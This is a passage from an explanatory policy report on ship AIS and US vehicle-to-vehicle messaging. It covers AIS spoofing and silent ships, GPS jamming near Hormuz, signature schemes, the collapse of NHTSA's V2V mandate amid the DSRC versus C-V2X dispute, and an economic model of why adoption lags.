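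The treaty doesn't cover warships, and most fishing boats and yachts are too small to fall under its AIS rule. Some countries go further. The US Coast Guard's *Vessel Requirements for Notices of Arrival and Departure and Automatic Identification System* (2015) extended the requirement to more commercial vessels, and the agency's rules let some of them use a cheaper Class B device instead of the Class A device that large ships carry. Class B devices transmit at lower power and usually report every 30 seconds. The simplest ones wait for a time slot that seems empty instead of reserving one.

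Many owners of small boats buy Class B equipment even though no law requires them to. A transmitter does little for its owner when few other vessels have receivers, but IMO's SOLAS rule made one worth buying by guaranteeing that every large merchant ship has a receiver. For several hundred dollars, a yacht owner can make the boat visible to the ships most likely to sink it.

### Evidence on collisions

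There is little direct evidence that AIS reduces collisions. *Navigating Danger* (2024), in which the campaign group Oceana argues that more vessels should carry AIS, cites a simulator experiment in which participants with AIS avoided possible collisions faster and more accurately than a group without it, but gives no figure for the difference. Such an experiment can isolate the effect of AIS, but people in a simulator know that researchers are watching them, and good decisions there may not lead to fewer collisions at sea. In 2003 Marie Lützen and Peter Friis-Hansen used a probability model to estimate how much AIS would help an officer react in time, but their result depended on assumptions about how officers behave.

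Oceana also points to the European Union, which has required AIS on fishing vessels longer than 49 feet since 2014. According to Oceana, the EU had not reported a year with more marine casualties than 2014 since then. This is weak evidence because it has no comparison group and casualties include accidents that AIS can't prevent, such as fires.

The original timetable might have produced better evidence. Ships of 3,000 to 10,000 tons would have had AIS a year before smaller ones, so researchers could have compared the two groups' collision rates over that year. The accelerated deadline removed most of that opportunity. AIS probably helps prevent collisions, because it can show a ship behind a bend that blocks radar and gives the officer a name to call on the radio. But nobody can say with much confidence how much it helps.

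AIS can also contribute to a collision if crews trust it too much. *AIS-assisted collisions* (2026), an article by the marine insurer Gard, describes four cases. In the worst, the tanker Sanchi collided with a bulk carrier in the East China Sea on 6 January 2018, and all 32 people on the tanker died. The tanker's AIS was broadcasting a course of 021 degrees at 8.8 knots, but its true course was 358 degrees at 10.5 knots. The broadcast figures came from a speed log that disagreed with the tanker's GPS. Over ten minutes, the two sets of figures lead to positions about 0.7 nautical miles apart. The bulk carrier's crew relied on the broadcast figures to judge how close the ships would pass, and didn't use radar to measure the tanker's movement.

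In another case, in July 2024, a bulk carrier hit one of two tankers anchored side by side near the Philippines. No AIS signal from either tanker appeared until about a minute before the collision, but both had been visible on the bulk carrier's radar for 40 minutes. The officer on watch was mainly using AIS. These cases show how a cooperative system can lead crews to neglect independent sensing, but they can't show whether AIS causes more collisions than it prevents, because avoided collisions aren't investigated.

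### From safety equipment to public tracking

AIS was meant partly for tracking from the start. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress ordered a system for following tankers there, and the SOLAS regulation requires AIS to be able to "monitor and track ships". But the tracking was intended for ships and coastal authorities. In December 2004, the month of the final deadline for most cargo ships, IMO condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports and urged governments to discourage it, subject to their own laws.

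This had little effect. Volunteers and companies set up receivers along coasts, and satellites later picked up signals from ships far out at sea. One commercial feed recorded 379,416 vessels in just over two months, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study of false ship positions worldwide. Sanctions officials use such data to look for visits to forbidden ports. Insurers check where their customers sail, and oil traders estimate exports by counting tankers.

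These uses changed the incentives on board. A captain has good reason to send accurate information to nearby ships, because a collision could sink them both. But the same broadcast reaches sanctions investigators thousands of miles away, which gives a captain carrying sanctioned oil a reason to turn it off or falsify it.

### Ships that go silent

The simplest failure is a ship that stops transmitting. Some crews do this to hide smuggling or illegal fishing, and others because they fear attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, and projectiles and drones hit merchant ships in the area. By May, captains were switching off their transponders to make their ships harder to target, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). The Joint Maritime Information Center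 (JMIC), which naval forces use to advise merchant shipping, said in November that vessels in the Gulf of Oman should keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats".

Turning off AIS makes a ship harder for attackers to find, but also harder for other ships to avoid, because their crews have only radar and their own eyes to detect it. It also distorts traffic counts. In November, JMIC (2026) reported that independent tracking data showed between a few and the low teens of transits a day through the strait, while US Navy data showed about 34 US-assisted transits a day. An analyst who relied on AIS alone would have missed more than half of the traffic.

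### Ships that send false information

A ship can also keep transmitting but give a false position or identity. Raymaker and colleagues explain that a sanctioned tanker might do this rather than stop transmitting because insurers and ports treat a long gap in a ship's record as a warning sign, and the tanker still needs insurance and somewhere to unload. People in the port can see the ship, so the deception works mainly on distant observers.

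One example is the tanker Hyperion, which the US, the EU and the UK sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. During voyages to China, its AIS sometimes showed it inland near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual, so the false positions probably came from the tanker itself. The study found that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels were probably falsifying their own data, depending on how strict the test was.

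Identity is just as easy to falsify. Tankers carrying Iranian oil have used the identities of demolished ships. In November 2026 a vessel called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites as a laden Iranian supertanker, apparently sailing past the US naval blockade outside the strait. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the vessel had no IMO number, the number a ship keeps for life, and no record of earlier voyages. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely false and that the ship might not exist.

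### Honest ships with false positions

In the third failure, the crew is honest and the equipment works normally, but someone spoofs GPS with a signal stronger than the satellites'. As with ADS-B, the AIS unit then broadcasts the wrong position to everyone nearby.

Ships in the Strait of Hormuz have faced both spoofing and jamming on a very large scale. Interference was already common before the war. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 1,000 Ships' GPS Jammed Near Iran Daily, Navy Group Says* (2025) reports that a French naval liaison group counted an average of 970 ships a day with jammed GPS in June 2025. Windward, which sells ship-tracking services, counted more than 1,650 ships with GPS or AIS interference across the Gulf region on 7 March 2026, up 55% in a week (*GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*). JMIC noted in April that conditions in the Gulf had improved after mid-March,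 but the problem returned. On 11 May about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that in November interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

A crew whose own ship appears to be at an airport will notice, and can navigate by radar and landmarks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the greater danger is that other crews see the false position. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, he describes a captain looking at a chart display with hundreds of ships circling in false locations. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest and normally carries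 130 to 150 vessels a day, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn. Attacks were the other main reason that traffic nearly stopped, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

False tracks also caused trouble on land. Around 10 March, ships near the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to sail in straight lines toward the strait. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that the energy analytics firm Kpler had to filter out strait crossings and port calls that never happened. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns that automated compliance systems may mistake such a track for a real port visit, which could put an innocent shipowner under suspicion.

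Experts disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys was "quite certain" that Iran was. Ramsey Faragher, a navigation specialist, told Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, that the most likely source was neighbouring countries trying to stop Iranian strikes. Both could be right about different days or places. If Faragher is right, much of the harm to shipping was a side effect of air defence.

#### Telling deception from dishonesty

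On a tracking website, a ship receiving a false GPS signal can look exactly like one whose crew is falsifying its data. Raymaker and colleagues distinguished the two by checking whether nearby ships had the same problem, since a false signal affects every receiver within reach, while a crew that falsifies its data usually acts alone. They first looked for physically implausible reports: a position on land, a speed above 60 knots, or a jump of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. If at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour failed these tests, they looked for other ships with similar errors in the same area.

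They found 31 zones where the errors clustered, and strong evidence of GPS spoofing in 22 of them. The typical zone included ships registered in 30 countries, so it is very unlikely that the ships coordinated false reports. One zone was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its reported position shifted onto a false straight line. Other ships had reported positions on the same line five months earlier, so a warning would have been possible.

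The method can't detect displacements under 5 kilometres. Crews would probably miss many of these too, and such small displacements may be more dangerous than one that makes a ship appear at an airport. The error in the Sanchi's predicted position, for example, would have been only about 1.3 kilometres after ten minutes.

### What a signature would and wouldn't fix

One proposed remedy is to add digital signatures to AIS messages. Each ship would sign its messages with a secret key, and any receiver could check the signature against a public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the ship's key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the contents are true.

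| Failure | Would a signature stop it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship stops transmitting | No | Radar, lookout, satellite images |
| Outsider uses a real ship's identity | Yes, unless the outsider has its key | Radio direction finding |
| Crew broadcasts a false position | No | Radar, satellite images |
| Honest ship has a deceived GPS receiver | No | Radar, landmarks, similar errors on nearby ships |

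In the last case, as with ADS-B, the position is already wrong when the transmitter signs it. Other crews might even trust the false position more because the signature is valid. Signatures would stop only some invented ships. A prankster couldn't sign for the Khat Shekan, but a government that issues keys to its own fleet could issue one to a ship that doesn't exist.

Signatures also take up space. A position report contains 168 bits and fits in one slot. With a 512-bit signature, a common size, it would need about three, so the two channels would have room for roughly 250 ships reporting every 10 seconds instead of 750. ADS-B has the same problem, though AIS has somewhat more room.

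Some researchers are looking for ways to check identity without changing the messages. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* uses the small imperfections that make each transmitter's signal different. A shore station first records signals from known ships. When a later message arrives, the station checks whether the signal matches any known transmitter, and whether it matches the ship named in the message. The second check is needed because a known ship might use another's identity. Ships would need no new equipment, but a station can recognise only transmitters it has recorded before. A ship that gives a false position under its own name would pass both checks.

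The planned successor to AIS, VDES (the VHF Data Exchange System), keeps the AIS channels, so older equipment can still read position reports, and adds others that can carry up to about 32 times as much data per second, including by satellite. Designers could put signatures and keys on the new channels. IMO has been working on rules to let ships carry VDES in place of a separate AIS unit. But as long as ships accept unsigned reports from older units, a forger can pretend to have one. To prevent this, regulators would eventually have to require signatures from everyone, including owners who bought Class B units voluntarily.

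None of this corrects a false GPS position. Ships need a better source of position for that. Researchers around the Baltic have tested R-Mode, in which ships measure their distance from shore transmitters, including VDES stations. Better satellite receivers would also help. Humphreys says that many ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and that some use a single frequency from the US system alone, while a smartphone can use four satellite systems. A crew could bring an iPad with a better chip onto the bridge, but he thinks the insurer would probably refuse to pay for a collision if it hadn't approved the device.

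## Road vehicles: why vehicle-to-vehicle messaging stalled

The engineers who designed V2V for American cars planned from the start for every message to carry a digital signature, which avoided a weakness of ADS-B and AIS. A regulator also wanted the system in every new car. Yet very few American cars can send a V2V message today, and by 14 December 2026 operators must shut down the radio technology that the regulator chose.

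### From a hard brake to a warning

A V2V device broadcasts a "basic safety message" ten times a second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety rules, set out the contents in its proposed mandate, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). The main items are:

- position to within 1.5 metres, about half the width of a lane, and elevation to within 3 metres, enough to tell a bridge from the road below it;
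- the time, to within a thousandth of a second;
- speed to within 1 km/h, plus heading, acceleration and rate of turn;
- the car's path over roughly the last 300 metres and its predicted path;
- its size, steering angle, lights and whether it is in a forward or reverse gear;
- a flag for events such as hard braking, a flat tyre or an inflated airbag.

Suppose a car, a truck and a second car are travelling in one lane at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The driver at the back can't see past the truck.

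1. The driver in front brakes hard. Once the car is slowing at more than 0.4 g, or about 3.9 metres per second every second, its V2V device sets the hard-braking flag.
2. Within 250 milliseconds of detecting the event, the device signs and broadcasts a message that contains the flag.
3. The rear car's device, which has a range of about 300 metres, receives the message and checks the signature.
4. Software in the rear car compares the two cars' positions and paths. The braking car is ahead, in the same lane and heading the same way, so it is a threat. A car braking on a bridge overhead would not be.
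5. The rear car warns its driver with a sound or a light.

The rear car covers 7.5 metres in those 250 milliseconds. Without V2V, its driver would learn of the danger only from the truck's brake lights. If the truck driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the message could arrive 1.25 seconds before the lights came on. At this speed, the rear car would travel 37.5 metres in that time. The warning requires V2V equipment in both cars but not in the truck.

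NHTSA proposed to regulate only the first three steps. The rule would have required new cars to send and receive messages, but not to warn their drivers. The agency left warnings to carmakers because it thought that competition would improve them and that test procedures weren't ready.

Radar and cameras work without messages from other vehicles, but they need a clear view. NHTSA argued that V2V would help most at intersections, where a building or another vehicle can hide the danger, and that its range was nearly double that of some sensors. But sensors can detect things that send no V2V messages, such as pedestrians, lane markings and cars without V2V, so NHTSA expected carmakers to combine the two.

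### Signing a message without naming the driver

Checking a signature requires confirming that the sender's key belongs to a genuine V2V device. A certificate is an authority's signed statement confirming this. Without certificates, nobody could exclude a faulty or hostile device, but if each car had one permanent certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city, much as hobbyists follow aircraft.

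Carmakers working with NHTSA designed a compromise called the Security Credential Management System. Each car receives 20 certificates for each week, none of which names the car or its owner. About every five minutes, the car switches to another certificate and changes the temporary ID in its messages. After about 100 minutes of driving, it has used all 20 and starts to reuse them. Someone who drives an hour a day would use each certificate about four times a week.

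The system also divides knowledge among several offices. One knows which car is asking for certificates but can't read them, and another creates the certificates without knowing which car will get them. They have to cooperate to exclude a car:

1. A car receives a message that can't be true, such as one that places another vehicle in the space it occupies itself. It saves the message as evidence and later reports it.
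2. A misbehaviour authority compares reports from different cars. It shouldn't rely on a single reporter, because a hostile driver could then get honest cars excluded.
3. If the evidence is strong enough, the authority asks the other offices to work out which certificates belong to the same device. They stop issuing certificates to it and release a code for a public revocation list.
4. Other cars use the code to recognise the device's remaining certificates, and ignore any message signed with them.

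A car that stores three years of certificates has 3,120 of them (20 × 52 × 3), but the list needs only one entry for the car. The calculation works only forward in time, so the published code doesn't reveal which earlier messages came from the car.

Privacy and accountability still conflict. Offices that can jointly link a car's certificates to exclude it could also link them to track it, under a court order or after a break-in. The European system avoids part of this problem by not revoking short-lived certificates. Its authorities instead refuse to issue more, so a bad device can keep sending valid messages until its supply runs out, which may take up to three months.

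Changing certificates also does little against an observer who receives every message, because the new ID appears almost exactly where the old one was a tenth of a second earlier. It works better against an observer with scattered receivers. NHTSA proposed to bar names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers from the messages, and to report a car's size only roughly so that unusual dimensions wouldn't identify it. As with ships, a car whose GPS receiver was fed false signals would still sign a false position.

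NHTSA also asked for comments on two looser options. One would have required no authentication. The other was a performance standard that would have let manufacturers choose their own method, as long as a receiver could confirm that a message came from a valid device and that nobody had altered it. Different manufacturers' methods might not have been compatible, as with identity systems for AI agents.

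### From reserved spectrum to a proposed mandate

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio use, consulted the Department of Transportation and set aside 75 MHz of spectrum for DSRC, the V2V technology derived from Wi-Fi. For more than a decade, almost no ordinary cars used it.

The first large test began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012. The University of Michigan ran it for the Department of Transportation with nearly 3,000 cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. Most could only transmit, and a few hundred could also warn their drivers. Devices from different suppliers exchanged messages successfully in ordinary traffic. NHTSA later based its accuracy requirement for speed on the results, as it knew of no false or missed warning in the pilot caused by an error in reported speed. But the pilot was far too small to show whether V2V reduces crashes.

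NHTSA published the proposed mandate on 12 January 2017, eight days before a change of president. It hoped to issue the final rule in 2019, start phasing in the requirement in 2021 and cover all new light vehicles by 2023. Its main estimates were:

| Item | NHTSA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost per new vehicle | $135–$301 |
| Total cost in 2051 | $2.2–$5.0 billion |
| Crashes prevented in 2051 | 424,901–594,569 |
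| Deaths prevented in 2051 | 955–1,321 |
| Value of the harm prevented in 2051 | $53–$71 billion |
| Year in which total benefits to date exceed total costs to date | 2029–2032 |

NHTSA chose 2051 because it would be the thirtieth year of the mandate, when nearly every car on the road would have V2V. The deaths prevented would equal about 3% to 4% of the 32,675 deaths on US roads in 2015. NHTSA counted benefits from only two applications, which warn drivers about cross traffic at intersections and about oncoming traffic when they turn left. It didn't require either one, and assumed that carmakers would add them about as fast as they had added earlier safety features. The crash estimates are therefore too uncertain to justify six digits of precision. The true figures could also have been higher, because other applications might have added benefits.

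The proposal rested on the economic argument that a buyer gains from V2V only if other people have it, and that those people gain from the buyer's purchase without paying for it. NHTSA considered making V2V optional but requiring carmakers that included it to follow the common standard. It rejected this option because it thought too few cars would be equipped.

The agency received 492 comments. Most of the organisations that responded, which included carmakers and their suppliers, broadly supported a mandate, according to NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register (2023). Most of the 350 or more individuals who commented were concerned about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields.

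### Two radios for the same message

By the time of the proposal, DSRC had a rival. C-V2X uses technology from mobile phone networks, although cars can also send each other C-V2X messages directly, without a phone mast. (V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", covers messages to roadside equipment and pedestrians as well as to other cars.)

A DSRC device monitors the channel and transmits when it is clear. A C-V2X device looks for a slot that recurs at regular intervals and reserves it for its next several messages. Both can carry the same basic safety message with the same signature, so the dispute was only about how to transmit it. But neither can decode the other's signal, so V2V would not help a DSRC car and a C-V2X car detect each other.

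DSRC's supporters pointed out that engineers had tested it for years and that carmakers could install it immediately. C-V2X's supporters claimed that it had a longer range, offered an easier path to 5G, and could share some hardware with the phone connection in cars that already needed one. Much of the comparative testing came from companies that sold one technology or the other.

NHTSA's proposal allowed other radios only if they could communicate with DSRC, so a C-V2X device alone wouldn't have complied. Carmakers disagreed about which technology to use. General Motors put DSRC in the Cadillac CTS in 2017, and Toyota announced in 2018 that it would start fitting DSRC to its US cars in 2021. In January 2019, Ford announced it would use C-V2X instead. Toyota suspended its plan that April, saying it needed more commitment from the rest of the industry and from the government.

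### The FCC divides the band

In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 MHz of the original 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and required vehicle systems in the remaining 30 MHz to switch to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), a later order, lists the reasons: DSRC services hadn't materialised in 20 years, other technologies or frequencies could provide many of the same safety features, and wider channels would make Wi-Fi faster. The FCC expected the change to bring $17.2 billion in benefits between 2022 and 2025, which it judged to outweigh the costs. NHTSA had left the value of the spectrum out of its own estimates and promised to include it in the final rule.

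Transportation groups sued to recover the 45 MHz, but a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2022. Carmakers also asked the FCC to reconsider in June 2021, and it refused in 2024. Meanwhile, the FCC's rules for the remaining 30 MHz still specified DSRC, so companies that wanted to use C-V2X needed special permission. The first group to apply included Audi, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover and two state transportation departments, according to ITS Digest's *FCC Announces Connected Vehicle Spectrum Waiver*. They received permission in April 2023, more than two years after the FCC had chosen C-V2X.

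The FCC's November 2024 order set permanent technical rules for C-V2X but did not settle which version to use. The specifications come in numbered releases, with Release 14 built on 4G and Release 16 on 5G. Autotalks, a chipmaker, told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 can't communicate with one another and asked it to name specific ones. T-Mobile replied that doing so would keep the technology from advancing. The FCC named none and said it expected the industry to make all equipment compatible. A dispute like the one between DSRC and C-V2X could therefore arise between two generations of C-V2X. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, by 5GAA, an industry group that promotes the technology, forecasts that carmakers will start installing the Release 16 version on a large scale between 2026 and 2029.

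#### The end of DSRC

The 2024 order gave DSRC users two years to convert or stop. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) confirms the final date as 14 December 2026, when the FCC will delete all DSRC roadside units from its licences. *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions no extension in its list of upcoming FCC deadlines or in the agenda for the FCC's 17 December meeting.

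The FCC is more flexible about devices inside vehicles. Utah's transportation department told the agency that nobody could switch these devices off remotely, and the FCC concluded that the few remaining were unlikely to cause much interference. Some old DSRC devices may therefore keep transmitting, though very few devices can still receive their signals.

Few operators have to convert. The FCC called DSRC deployment over two decades "extremely sparse" and counted 124 active licensees in February 2025, many of whom probably had no equipment in the part of the band that went to Wi-Fi. But those who had invested early bore the cost. Jon Peha, a former FCC chief technologist, told Smart Cities Dive that existing DSRC infrastructure would no longer be useful. USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) estimates that replacing the roadside units along 28 miles of interstate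 highway in Nashville would cost $1.8 million. Utah and others asked the FCC to make the new Wi-Fi users pay. The FCC declined, partly because it saw no practical way to collect money from the owners of unlicensed devices.

### Why NHTSA withdrew the proposal

NHTSA withdrew the mandate on 20 November 2023, citing in its Federal Register notice the appearance of a new V2V protocol and the FCC's changes to the rules for the band. NHTSA had based its technical requirements and its estimates of effectiveness on DSRC, which the FCC was now phasing out. NHTSA said it would need "significant analysis" before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate. It said the technology still held "tremendous promise" and did not conclude that V2V was unsafe or ineffective.

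These reasons explain why NHTSA couldn't revive the proposal in 2023, but not why it hadn't finished the rule earlier. In November 2017, the Associated Press reported that the new administration had quietly set the mandate aside, although NHTSA denied having made a final decision. C-V2X was just emerging then, and the FCC's vote was three years away. A general reluctance to issue new regulations probably contributed to the delay, which gave both later obstacles time to develop.

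The two agencies also undermined each other's plans. NHTSA needed the FCC to keep the spectrum available, but the FCC cited 20 years of disuse as a reason not to, and a mandate would have ended that disuse. The FAA did not face this conflict over ADS-B, because the aviation frequencies were already used for safety and no rival industry had a realistic claim to them.

### What supporters and critics got right

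Two think tanks, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and the Niskanen Center in Washington, opposed the mandate, mainly because it would commit every carmaker to DSRC while phone networks and on-board sensors were improving quickly. Events have largely supported them on the technology. If NHTSA had kept to its timetable, carmakers would have been preparing to install DSRC in millions of cars when the FCC voted to phase it out. But the FCC might not have done so if those cars had been on the way, so the lack of a mandate may have contributed to DSRC's failure.

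The critics were also right about sensors. Nearly all new American cars now have automatic emergency braking, which relies on radar or cameras and works even if no other car has it. Carmakers representing almost the whole US market agreed in 2016 to install it voluntarily, and NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 requiring a more capable version. Automatic braking already prevents some of the rear-end collisions that V2V might have prevented. It is less effective when the other car is hidden behind a building, the kind of danger that NHTSA's crash estimates mostly concerned.

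The mandate's supporters predicted that V2V wouldn't spread without it, and so far it hasn't. Neither 5G nor competition between carmakers has produced a large US fleet of cars that warn each other directly. But this was hardly a fair test of voluntary adoption, because for much of the period carmakers didn't know which radio technology would remain legal, so even a company that believed in V2V had good reason to wait.

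In 2016 Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and New America's Open Technology Institute asked the FCC to halt DSRC until the industry had addressed privacy and cybersecurity. After the FCC divided the band, the two groups argued that carmakers should use the remaining 30 MHz only for safety, because advertising and other paid services would earn money sooner and draw investment away from safety. ITS America, a transportation technology association, replied that paid services would give companies a reason to install the equipment. The FCC allowed other traffic-related uses but gave safety messages priority. Too few cars use the band to tell yet which side was right.

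The Institute of Transportation Engineers and the FCC disagreed over whether 30 MHz of spectrum is enough for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messaging. The Institute told the FCC that more advanced uses, such as cars sharing what their sensors detect, would probably be lost. The FCC said that 30 MHz would support basic safety services and that the industry should test the limits of what it had before asking for more. The basic safety message probably fits in 30 MHz. Sharing sensor data takes more capacity, but it would make the first equipped cars more useful because each could report pedestrians and cars without V2V.

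### The United States, Europe, Japan and China

None of these four is known to require V2V in ordinary new cars at the end of 2026.

| Place | Radio for direct messages | Main policy | In use at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | C-V2X, with DSRC ending on 14 December | Federal grants and a non-binding national plan | Local projects, few private cars |
| European Union | Mostly ITS-G5, the European relative of DSRC | Reserved spectrum, no single required radio | Many Volkswagen models, some motorway equipment |
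| Japan | A national system at 760 MHz | Voluntary fitting | Some Toyota and Lexus cars, selected intersections |
| China | C-V2X | One national choice of radio, city pilots, safety-rating points | Roadside networks in pilot cities, a minority of new cars |

5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) uses "C-V2X" for both direct messages and messages over a mobile network. Counts of "C-V2X cars" may therefore include cars that get traffic alerts over a mobile network but can't send messages directly to nearby cars.

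#### The United States

Public projects now lead US deployment. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million federal programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah, each of which must show that its system works before receiving money for the next phase. Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona planned one for later that year. The Arizona project is meant to link 750 physical and virtual roadside units to about 400 buses, emergency vehicles and trucks, according to RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Elsewhere, states are still replacing old equipment. California was converting test units from DSRC to C-V2X in 2026, according to its transportation department (Caltrans, 2026).

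The demonstrations in Texas and Utah concentrated on messages between vehicles and the roadside, such as warnings to drivers about to run a red light. This is a sensible place to start because the driver of the first equipped car in a city gets nothing from V2V but can benefit immediately from a traffic signal that transmits. Carmakers' own vehicles took part in both demonstrations, which suggests continued interest, though not a commitment to sell the equipment. ITS America put the cost of covering the whole country at $6.5 billion, according to an industry press release in Telematics Wire.

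#### The European Union

In March 2019 the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a detailed rule made under powers from an existing law, to set common specifications for V2X. The act would not have required carmakers to install the equipment, but companies that did would have had to use ITS-G5 for direct messages, and C-V2X could be added only after a review. Volkswagen and Renault supported the act, while BMW and telecom companies such as Deutsche Telekom wanted C-V2X on equal terms. The European Parliament let it pass in April, but the Council, which represents national governments, rejected it in July over the choice of radio.

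In 2020 the Commission reserved spectrum for safety-related transport messages without choosing a radio technology. Volkswagen made ITS-G5 standard on the Golf that year and later on its ID. electric cars. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* reported that other carmakers were waiting for a clear spectrum decision and for a plan to award points for V2X in European safety ratings. It also suggested that Volkswagen's plan to extend the technology to all its brands had stalled. The article forecast a possible EU mandate around 2029, but no binding decision has followed.

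Volkswagen now has well over a million V2V-equipped cars on European roads, and motorway operators in Austria and Germany send them roadworks warnings. A very large carmaker can adopt V2V before its competitors more easily than a small one can, because its own cars will meet each other on the road. Volkswagen has built the largest group of V2V cars in Europe without a mandate, but its cars still get no direct warnings from most other makes.

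#### Japan

Toyota began selling ITS Connect in Japan in 2015. The system lets equipped cars exchange messages with one another and with roadside units at some intersections, and can warn drivers of an approaching ambulance. By March 2018 more than 100,000 Toyota and Lexus cars had it. They use a reserved 760 MHz channel, so they can't communicate with equipped cars in Europe, China or the United States. This matters little to drivers in an island country, but carmakers have to develop separate equipment for export. The Japanese government has been preparing to open part of the 5.9 GHz band, which other countries use, for newer systems. Japan avoided the American dispute over which radio to use by choosing one early, but most of its cars still don't have V2V.

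#### China

China's industry ministry reserved 20 MHz for C-V2X in 2018. National plans have since promoted roadside equipment, and in 2024 the government chose 20 pilot cities and city groups to connect vehicles, roads and shared computing systems. The country's main crash-test programme began to award points for some V2X warnings that year. Several carmakers, including some foreign brands, sell cars with direct C-V2X in China, but most new models there lack it.

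China is the best evidence that choosing one radio technology isn't enough to get V2V adopted. Its carmakers have known since 2018 which technology to use, and public money has paid for much of the roadside equipment, but most still haven't made direct messaging standard equipment. Buyers may prefer good sensors and mobile connections. That would fit both NHTSA's argument that people won't buy V2V for one another's benefit and the critics' view that cars can gain much of the same safety benefit in other ways.

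## What explains the different outcomes

Regulators completed the mandates for ADS-B and AIS but not the one for V2V, although all three systems broadcast much the same information. This is partly because a V2V device doesn't benefit its owner until it is within range of another, which rarely happens for years after the first cars have one.

### How often two equipped vehicles meet

If a share p of vehicles has the equipment and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in a meeting have it is p². When 10% of vehicles are equipped, only 1% of meetings are between two equipped vehicles. At 50%, the figure is 25%, and at 90% it is 81%.

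A rule that covers only new cars raises p slowly. If owners replace one sixteenth of the fleet each year and always scrap unequipped cars first, equipage reaches 50% after eight years. By then half of all cars carry the device, but it works in only a quarter of meetings. Real turnover is slower still. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million light vehicles in the United States and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, or about one for every eighteen vehicles. Some new cars also end up in scrapyards early, while some old ones last for decades. The forecast that NHTSA published with its 2017 proposal was therefore less optimistic than the simple model:

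| Years after the rule starts | Simple model: cars equipped | Simple model: both cars equipped | NHTSA: cars with radios | NHTSA: cross-traffic warning possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 63% | 39% | 56% | 26% |
| 15 | 94% | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 82% |

The figures in NHTSA's final column are lower than the squares of those in its radio column because the agency expected carmakers to add warning software some years after the radios. A cross-traffic warning requires radios in both cars and software in at least one. In year 10, NHTSA expected 55.8% of cars to have radios and 33.7% to have the software as well. The chance that two cars that meet have the equipment for this warning is 2 × 0.558 × 0.337 − 0.337², or about 26%. (The subtraction avoids double-counting meetings in which both cars have the software.) A left-turn warning requires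 the software in the turning car, so the chance is only 0.558 × 0.337, or 19%.

The costs would have arrived much sooner than the benefits. NHTSA expected the equipment to cost $3.3 to $4.6 billion in year 5 and to prevent 23 to 31 deaths that year. In year 20 it would cost about the same but prevent 789 to 1,087 deaths. An administration that imposed the rule would have left office long before most of the benefit appeared.

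Equipped vehicles can meet each other more often than they would at random. If a tenth of a country's cars have V2V and all of them stay in one fully equipped city, a tenth of the country's meetings are between equipped cars, instead of a hundredth. Ground equipment also helps, because a controller's receiver can pick up every aircraft that transmits. If a share p of aircraft transmit, the controller can track p of them rather than p².

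### When an owner will buy the equipment

Let b be the value of the device to one owner when everyone else has it, s its value when nobody else does, and c its cost. An owner who considers only their own interest will equip if

p × b + s ≥ c.

The formula uses p because the owner already knows that their own vehicle will have the device.

In the first case, the device has no value on its own, so s is zero. If b is $1,000 and c is $250, which is close to NHTSA's first-year estimate for the cheaper V2V design, an owner will buy once equipage reaches 25%, where p × $1,000 equals $250. The first buyer would pay $250 and get no value, and a buyer at 10% equipage would get only $100 of value. Nobody buys, so equipage stays at zero, even though each owner would be $750 better off if everyone bought. Economists call this excess inertia. With the turnover above, a new-car rule would bring equipage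 past 25% after four years, and in principle the government could then repeal it.

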